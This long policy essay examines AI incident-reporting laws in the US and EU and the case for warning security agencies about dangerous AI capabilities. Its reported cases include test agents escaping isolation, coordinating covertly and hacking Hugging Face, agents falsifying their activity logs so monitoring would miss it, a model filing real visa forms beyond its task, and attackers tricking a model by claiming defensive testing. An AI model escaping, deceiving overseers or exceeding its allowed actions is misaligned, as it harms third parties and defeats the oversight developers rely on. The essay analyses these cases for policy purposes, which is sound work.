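Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner in the most serious cases. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the Commission's draft guidance for complying with it. The duty applies when a diagnostic model seriously harms patients, a case that CISA's voluntary playbook leaves out. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August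 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but that date may no longer hold because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on which the article depends.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (audits from 2028) | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | August 2026 in the 2024 text; may be later |
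| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Without undue delay; the code sets 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
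| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
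| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The European fines are much larger. Latham & Watkins point out that the higher of the two figures applies, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million.

Both the American and European definitions treat harm as something that happens on a particular day. If a chatbot slightly worsens the delusions of thousands of users over a year, its developer may never have a single event to report.

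### One break-in, tested against each law

Suppose an AI agent escapes a test run by its developer and breaks into another company's server. Nobody is hurt, the server holds no personal data, and repairs cost $200,000.

Under the state laws, the incident doesn't fit the first category because nobody was injured, even if the server held a frontier model's weights. The second seems a closer fit, since an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but $200,000 is far below the required $1 billion. The developer has arguably lost control of its model, which is the third category, but that also requires death or bodily injury.

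The fourth category requires no injury. If the agent found an unsecured route to the internet, it deceived nobody and the developer has nothing to report. If it falsified its logs so that the developer's monitoring would miss the escape, the incident might qualify. The developer would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and whether the test was "designed to elicit this behavior", which a test of hacking skill may not be. Only the developer has the evidence to answer these questions, and it has an interest in concluding that it need not report.

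The incident doesn't fit the EU's definition easily either. It caused no death, injury or irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and a breach of fundamental rights is hard to argue because no personal data was involved. Whether $200,000 of repairs amounts to "serious harm to property" is debatable. A company that had signed the code of practice would probably report the incident anyway, under the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. Article 73 would apply only if the agent was part of a high-risk system.

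Older American laws would add little to what companies must report. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, but companies can keep other intrusions private.

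### The Hugging Face breach

California had to apply its definition to a real case within months of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quoted a spokesperson for the office as saying the law was not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

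Later that month, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding is relevant to the fourth category, the only one the breach had any real chance of meeting. Snow could still be right, because the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. But the finding shows that an incident can start to look reportable only after outsiders have examined it. Fischer and Presta concluded at the end of November that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition.

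Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The statute requires an annual review of its definitions of frontier developers and frontier models, starting by January 2027, but the review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

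OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach is still in dispute, partly because it caused no serious harm. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but, as Fischer and Presta note, they aren't binding.

The other concerns unreleased models. TNW argues that the duties in Article 55 begin only when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that an internal research model it never released was mainly responsible for the incident. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in the real world. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this applies to a model that escapes a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI could argue that it intended no real-world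 test, and its critics could answer that Hugging Face's servers were real. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes agents built on both the unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market by then, the argument for an exemption is weaker.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The Hugging Face breach is the main example in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for a research organisation that studies AI governance. Kara points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI developers and the companies their agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The brief recommends that policymakers:

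1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to establish whose agent was involved;
5. specify which data frontier developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbor arrangements that encourage early and candid reports;
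7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

The first two recommendations matter most because they address separate gaps. The state laws already cover a developer's internal use of its models, but they exclude most incidents because they require death, injury or enormous damage. A duty to report near misses would change that. In the EU, the second recommendation would do more, because even a very harmful incident might fall outside Article 55 if the model was still in testing.

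Lawmakers would still have to define a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. That definition works for research, but in a statute that imposes fines it could cover almost every software fault. The bill that New York first passed is a better model because it named particular events, such as a critical failure of controls, and required evidence of increased risk. It would probably have covered the break-in described above. New York's new office may be able to repair some of the damage itself. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), it can consider additional reporting requirements, although this power probably does not extend to rewriting the definition of an incident.

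The fourth recommendation also has a clear example. According to Arnold and Llerena, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed five days later that the agents were its own. The fifth would prevent developers from destroying evidence by routinely deleting logs before anyone asks for them. In the sixth, GovAI accepts one argument for voluntary sharing, that companies say more when they fear punishment less.

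The seventh shows a weakness in the state laws that a broader definition would not fix. Officials may pass a report to other parts of government, but the laws do not expressly give them a role in warning other developers or the company that the agent attacked. A developer could therefore report on time while that company kept using passwords that had been stolen.

### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and might "not produce information that's all that useful". He would prefer a system focused on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, would not go as far as GovAI either. She suggested mandatory reporting of deaths,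 disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary reporting of near misses and operational failures.

A flood of trivial reports is a serious risk for a law that covers every business using AI. The risk is smaller for laws that cover only the few companies able to train frontier models, and California's experience so far suggests that its reporting threshold is too high. Near misses could still be numerous, since monitoring software may block an agent many times a day. A law could require prompt reports of the few cases in which an agent got past several safeguards, and periodic totals for the rest. Large developers could include these totals in the summaries they already have to send all three states, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

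The state laws don't require a root cause in the first report, and they allow amendments, which addresses the complaint that short deadlines produce wrong reports. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about premature root causes would be a fair criticism of a law that required one in the first report.

Thierer also raised the prospect of lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that a company that reports incidents, learns from others' reports and makes improvements has documentary evidence that it acted reasonably. That is true if the company did act reasonably, but if it ignored warnings, a report might help the other side. California's exemption from public-records law does not protect companies from being sued.

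Perhaps the most awkward objection to mandatory reporting is that requiring companies to report the incidents they discover can discourage them from looking. For example, a developer could avoid having to report escaped agents by not searching its logs for them. New York's and Illinois's "reasonable belief" standard prevents a company from ignoring facts it already has, but doesn't require it to collect more. Independent audits, record-keeping rules and employees who are free to speak might help.

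Companies also complain of conflicting duties. One incident could require reports to three states under two deadlines, to the EU under another definition and to investors under a third. Within the United States the conflict is mostly paperwork, because the states share a definition and a report that meets the 72-hour deadline would also meet California's. Latham & Watkins expects developers already prepared for California's and New York's rules to need only modest adjustments for Illinois's reporting duties. The states also let developers comply by following a federal standard if officials have designated it as equivalent or stricter, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

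Congress has yet to create such a standard. Merken and Scarcella reported in mid-September that one federal bill, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand evidence that AI companies were taking precautions against harm. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts, so neither the FRONTIER Act nor any rival bill had established that duty.

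## The case for warning national security agencies first

Supporters of warning security agencies first want the most serious information to go to those agencies before anyone publishes it. A report can reach California's emergency office on time without reaching the people who track foreign hackers, and a warning between rival developers may not reach them either.

The main argument for warning national security agencies first is that government and industry each have information the other needs. Agencies see attacks under way and often know who is behind them, while developers know what their newest models can do and who is trying to misuse them. For example, an agency may know that a foreign group wants to sabotage water utilities, but not that a new model could get the group past the step where it always fails. The model's developer may know about that capability but not about the group,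 so neither can judge how urgent the threat is without the other's information.

Who hears first also matters, because news that a model can do something dangerous is useful to attackers. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, argue that countermeasures will come in time only if malicious groups either don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. A private warning means these groups find out later, and governments can use the extra time in ways companies can't, such as ordering federal departments to patch their systems.

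### How coordinated disclosure would work

O'Brien and colleagues, who interviewed 66 experts, borrowed their scheme from cybersecurity. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and waits for a fix before publishing. A dangerous capability is harder to deal with because the developer can't fix it alone. The weaknesses it exposes may be in thousands of hospitals and power stations. The scheme therefore adds a central office, the coordinator, between those who find a capability and those who can defend against it:

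1. A finder obtains evidence of a dual-use capability. The finder could be the developer's own test team, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder privately tells the developer and the coordinator, which would ideally be a US government office that Congress has chosen for the job.
3. The coordinator triages the report and sends it to the agency that leads on that kind of risk. If the capability is serious, it also convenes a working group.
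4. The lead agency checks the evidence, preferably with tests of its own, and decides whether to alert more senior officials.
5. Defenders prepare. Agencies and infrastructure operators fix weaknesses, the developer restricts the model and guards it better, and other businesses do what they can. Companies that make DNA to order, for instance, could improve their screening for dangerous sequences.

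O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a developer finds, partway through training, that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws so that operators can patch them. A year later, an adversary builds an equally capable model and attacks, but achieves very little.

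The example explains the purpose of the scheme well, but it assumes that the hardest parts go right: that CISA has the skill to repeat the test, that the utilities install the patches, and that the adversary needs a year to catch up.

Many of the experts also thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues warned that this vagueness could lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability for staying silent, and others to hold back because they weren't sure the law protected a particular report.

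Kolt and colleagues described in more detail what developers would report. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes deception, long-term planning and power-seeking, as well as hacking, biology and weapons development. Developers would also send the results of safety tests and explain their safeguards, including times when their own review procedures failed. Only the government would receive statistics on how people use each model. Cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field.

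Telling the agencies first is compatible with Kolt and colleagues' plan to share this evidence with outside experts and other developers. O'Brien and colleagues saw their coordinator as a minimum and expected other channels to operate alongside it.

### What the United States has adopted

The nearest American equivalent is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.

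Developers can then take part voluntarily. They may ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

The order also directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with willing companies to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches in order of priority. This resembles the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but it handles software flaws rather than reports that a developer's model has learned to find them by the thousand.

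The order's tests cover only cyber skills, not biology, although the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISSI (called CAISI until this autumn), has voluntary agreements with major developers that also cover biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's primary government contact for testing. But the NSA director decides which models the new evaluations may include, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) pointed out.

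| What O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Congress chooses a coordinator for capability reports | It has not done so; the NSA, CAISSI and the clearinghouse each do part of the job |
| Stronger duties to report dual-use capabilities | Trump repealed the 2023 Biden order that required some reports; giving access before release is voluntary |
| A lead agency for each kind of risk | The June order assigns roles for cyber risks only |
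| Government takes part in testing models | CAISSI tests under voluntary agreements, and the NSA has a classified process |
| A common language for capability reports | October's federal guidance defines control incidents, not capabilities |
| Developers put dangerous skills to defensive use | Project Glasswing does this privately; the June order provides for trusted partners |

The United States has therefore adopted more of the testing than of the reporting. This matters most for timing. O'Brien and colleagues wanted defenders to hear about a capability when it first appeared, even if that was in the middle of a training run. The June order allows a developer to come forward that early, but also to wait until a month before sharing the finished model with partners, or not to come forward at all.

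### How one report can change a ranking

An invented example shows what a capability report could do for an agency's priorities. Suppose that officials rank three threats by expected harm over the next year:

expected harm = likelihood × harm if it happens

They think a successful attack on water systems would cost $10 billion but is unlikely, because three things have to happen. A capable group has to try (20%), cross from the utility's office network to the computers that control the pumps (10%), and do damage before the staff stop it (50%). The likelihood of all three is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%.

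Then a developer reports that its new model can make the crossing, which almost no one could do before. Officials expect attackers to obtain a similar model within months, so they raise the second figure from 10% to 50%. The likelihood becomes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%.

| Invented threat | Harm if it happens | Likelihood before | Expected harm before | Likelihood after | Expected harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
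| Ransomware in hospitals | $500 million | 60% | $300 million | 60% | $300 million |
| Tax refund fraud | $200 million | 90% | $180 million | 90% | $180 million |
| Attack on water systems | $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | 5% | $500 million |

The water attack moves from last place to first. But the developer's report changed only one of the three figures, and the agency's own intelligence could reverse the result. If the agency learned that no capable group was interested in water systems and cut the first figure to 2%, the expected harm would fall to $50 million, and the attack would rank last again. If it found a hostile group already inside several utilities' office networks, the expected harm could exceed $2 billion. The utilities know most about the third figure, so they need to be consulted too.

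Real estimates would be much less certain than these, and officials could dispute any of them, but the example still shows which fact each party contributes.

### What governments learned, and what they did

The first prominent case came before the June order. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic described a group that it judged with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few. The attackers persuaded the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, though some of the passwords it reported obtaining didn't work.

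Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it while closing accounts, notifying victims and contacting the authorities. The public learned of it two months later. Officials learned that a foreign service was already using an American product to automate most of an intrusion. Anthropic did not say what the authorities did with this information. The visible response came from the House Homeland Security Committee, which asked the company to testify.

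The government reacted much more visibly to Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that this model was unusually good at hacking and that the company would not release it generally. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

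*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the June order to that announcement. So a warning about a capability helped change federal policy in about two months, before anyone had reported a catastrophe. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a related model that Anthropic had just released to the public, and the company had to withdraw both.

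OpenAI had an easier experience. It showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do. At the government's request, it first released the model on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The public doesn't know what officials learned in those twelve days or what they wanted done before they agreed.

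Testing before release has since become more formal. Google and Microsoft agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. In August, the administration completed the voluntary framework under Trump's AI order, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported, but did not publish it.

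Britain has been more open about results. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network unaided in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network had no deliberately planted way in, but the test was easier than a real attack in some respects because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

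OpenAI had given both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and the Institute concluded that its own test results supported that rating. This is a good use of government testing, because officials no longer had to take the developer's word for how dangerous its product was, and by publishing the result they gave every network owner a reason to secure their network quickly. It is too early to say which British priorities changed.

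An odder case led the White House to demand reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic told the department about the applications on 8 October.

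*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported the administration's response the next day. The administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said all AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. A few days later, it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for notifying the government.

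The visa forms did little harm, and a government that ranked threats carefully would probably not have put them near the top. They got attention because the website belonged to the government. The episode did expose a gap, since officials heard about the May application five months late, but it also shows that governments can set priorities based on embarrassment, not only on expected harm.

### Warnings from government to industry

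Companies have less reason to report to a security agency if they never hear anything back. The agency also needs companies to act on what it knows, because it doesn't run the models and owns few of the networks that attackers want to enter.

Two public warnings this autumn show the kind of information agencies can send back to industry. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned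 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Developers that learn of illicit reselling from the British warning can search for customer accounts that many people seem to be using. The warning also includes sensible advice for ordinary businesses, which is to do the basic security work they have been putting off. However, both warnings came about two months after the activity began. Agencies may have told some companies privately before then, and a pattern takes time to confirm, but small firms that rely on public notices were exposed until the warnings came out.

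The June order does not guarantee that developers will hear anything back about their own models, because it provides for agencies to share their assessments "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that this wording allows agencies to tell developers very little, and that the order sets no deadlines for a response. A developer could hand over its model for 30 days and then release it without learning what the NSA had found. Agencies will sometimes need to hide how they know something, but they could still tell a developer which behaviour to fix and by what date.

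States and cities are less involved in these discussions, even though they run many of the schools, water systems and hospitals that hackers attack. In May, Senate Democrats (2026) published a letter in which their leader, Chuck Schumer, asked the homeland security secretary how his department would warn states and cities about flaws that frontier models find. The previous year, the department had suspended funding for the Multi-State ISAC, which passed threat intelligence to state and local governments. Schumer cited estimates that models like Mythos would be widely available within six to twelve months, and asked for a plan by 1 July.

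The June order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That would be valuable, but a small water utility with one part-time technician may need someone to install patches more than it needs another tool or warning.

### Secrecy

The administration's testing framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had read it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would affect Britain, because the UK AI Security Institute needs access to American models.

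Critics on both the left and right think this secrecy has turned a voluntary programme into a compulsory one. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, concluded in June that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. The order's text supports neither reading, but OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction when it limited GPT-5.6, because the government had forced a competitor's models off the market only two weeks earlier.

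Companies will report less if they believe a frank report could lead to them losing a product. Supporters of voluntary sharing raise this objection to regulators, and it applies more strongly here. A company that faces a fine under state law at least knows the maximum. Wilson Sonsini pointed out that developers would struggle to contest a decision to designate their model as covered, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard.

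Supporters are right that agencies should keep some things secret, such as an unpatched flaw in a power grid. But attackers gain very little from knowing which models the framework covers, who decides and how a developer can appeal. The government could publish those rules and keep its test results classified.

Security agencies can also use what they learn for their own purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones, and a report that a model can find hidden flaws could help it do both. The US government already has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. A similar process for AI capabilities, with a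 presumption in favour of defence and a record of every exception, would make companies' cooperation easier to justify.

### Whose threats count

Security agencies look for adversaries, but many of the harms AI causes don't involve one. The NSA would have little interest in a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions or a diagnostic model that misses tumours after a bad update, however many people were affected. The June order covers neither case. If most of the government's AI experts work on security, fewer will be available to help consumer and medical regulators.

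This is a good argument against sending everything to security agencies, but it is weak against telling them first about capabilities that could cause mass harm. A health regulator can do little about a model that breaks into power stations. O'Brien and colleagues would send different risks to different lead agencies, including the health department for biological weapons. The same coordinator could pass everyday harms to the regulators who deal with them.

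Companies may also shape what officials worry about. A developer decides which tests to run and which results to mention, and an alarming result can be good publicity. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not establish how much better Mythos was in practice at finding them. The warning was therefore justified, though the public evidence was weaker on finding flaws, one of the abilities that had caused the most alarm.

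A company can also raise concerns about another company's product. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had taken concerns about safety at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models. Its concerns may well have been sound, and the article does not show that they led to the export controls. Still, an official who receives such a warning needs a neutral expert to check it, and the expert's findings must not depend on which company has better contacts.

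Large companies have also had an advantage in learning the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that big developers had seen the secret framework while open-source developers had largely been left out. This imbalance could distort agencies' understanding of threats as well as competition. The British warning in November listed cheap open models among the attackers' main tools, so agencies need to hear from the people who build and study them.

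### CAISSI's independence

CAISSI is the obvious body to check what companies tell the government, but its position has weakened during 2026. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, cites two former officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

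The center has also lacked stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor left after a few months. The Associated Press says the successor resigned, but in an August letter Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, cited reports that the White House had forced both men out. The head of NIST now runs the center as acting director.

In June officials told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the administration put the new order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. Khanna complained in August that the center was withholding findings about how Chinese models manipulate content. The center had not resumed publication by November. Its research has support from both parties. Republican senator Ted Budd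 (2026) argued in June that more of it would help American developers and make the country more competitive.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others told the AP that the center might gain prominence and money by working closer to the president. It could use the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

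Kolt and colleagues wanted any government recipient to be able to keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what it learns and do so impartially. Moving closer to the White House may help CAISSI get action, but it does not make the center more impartial, and the departures make it harder to keep technical staff. None of the reporting shows that anyone has changed a finding. But outsiders have been unable to check since the center stopped publishing, and a company that loses a product to export controls has little reason to believe that the decision was based on the evidence.

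Congress could protect the findings without moving the center out of the White House's reach. It could give the director a fixed term, require the center to send its full results to the intelligence committees, and have it publish a summary of each evaluation once it is safe to do so.

### What would show that priorities improved

Governments have acted on information from industry, but this does not show that they now prioritize threats better. Export controls on one company's models might have prevented serious attacks, or they might have taken up officials' time while criminals used open models that no American order could withdraw.

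The most direct evidence of whether capability reports help an agency would be a dated record of its priorities before and after each important report, with the reason for any change and the staff or money moved as a result. If agencies receive dozens of reports and their priorities never change, the reports are not helping. An inspector general or a congressional committee could read the classified record and publish totals.

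Agencies could also check their forecasts. If officials gave each of 20 possible attacks a 10% chance of happening within a year, about two should happen in that time. Over several years, estimates that use developers' reports should be more accurate than estimates that don't. The rarest and worst threats will never produce enough events to count, so agencies would need to use an exercise instead. Two teams of analysts could rank the same threats, one with the developers' reports and one without, and independent experts who had seen all the evidence could judge which team did better.

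Lead time is easier to measure. An agency could record when it learned of each capability, when attackers first used something similar, and the share of exposed systems that operators had fixed by then. If the agency learns of a capability in April and attackers first use something similar in October, but utilities have patched only a tenth of the affected systems, the warning gave defenders six months and they made little use of that time.

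In O'Brien and colleagues' example, successful attacks eventually fall. That would be welcome but hard to interpret, because attackers might have changed targets or defenders might have improved for other reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of suggestions for strengthening the June order, argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions alone. The same standard should apply to agencies that ask companies for their most sensitive information, and so far neither the NSA nor CAISSI has published figures that would meet it.

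## The case for public reports and independent investigation

The Frontier Model Forum, a state emergency office and the NSA can each learn of an AI incident without telling the people it harmed, the small firms that build on the model involved or the researchers who might find the cause. Advocates of public reporting argue that these groups need to know too. A clinic, for example, can't warn its patients if it doesn't know that an AI agent copied their files.

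Even an honest company has trouble explaining its own failures. The engineers who investigate may be the ones who missed the first warning, the lawyers expect lawsuits, and the managers choose which questions to ask. Giving the government the company's account in confidence doesn't help much if officials have nothing to check it against. Publication lets victims and outside experts compare the account with what they know, and an independent investigator can look for what the company left out.

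The 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test of this argument because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts of it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents with the usual safeguards off, in environments that it meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got online, found exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and used them to break into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for some of it. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets on Hugging Face's live platform and downloaded four private code repositories.

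| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave one another notes in an internal software store, and some reach the internet | One OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to the hacking tests | On-call staff, who advise that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the store, and shut it down | Incident responders, but their leaders don't see the significance of the agents' messages |
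| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests; agents build a new message board and get online again | The agents' escape goes unnoticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public and the police, but not whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
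| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility | The public |

Hugging Face discovered the breach itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens. It also reported that commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The disclosure recommended that other companies have such a model ready before they need one. Any small business could follow that advice without belonging to an information-sharing body.

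OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI might have made the connection anyway, but it had learned of the unexplained attack from the disclosure four days earlier.

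OpenAI conceded in a 37-page report published on 26 August that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI left out the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents. Hugging Face's post-mortem, published four weeks earlier, was a few pages shorter but contained more technical evidence.

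### What METR could and couldn't investigate

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report.

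The two sides had agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how OpenAI investigated the breach and planned to prevent another.

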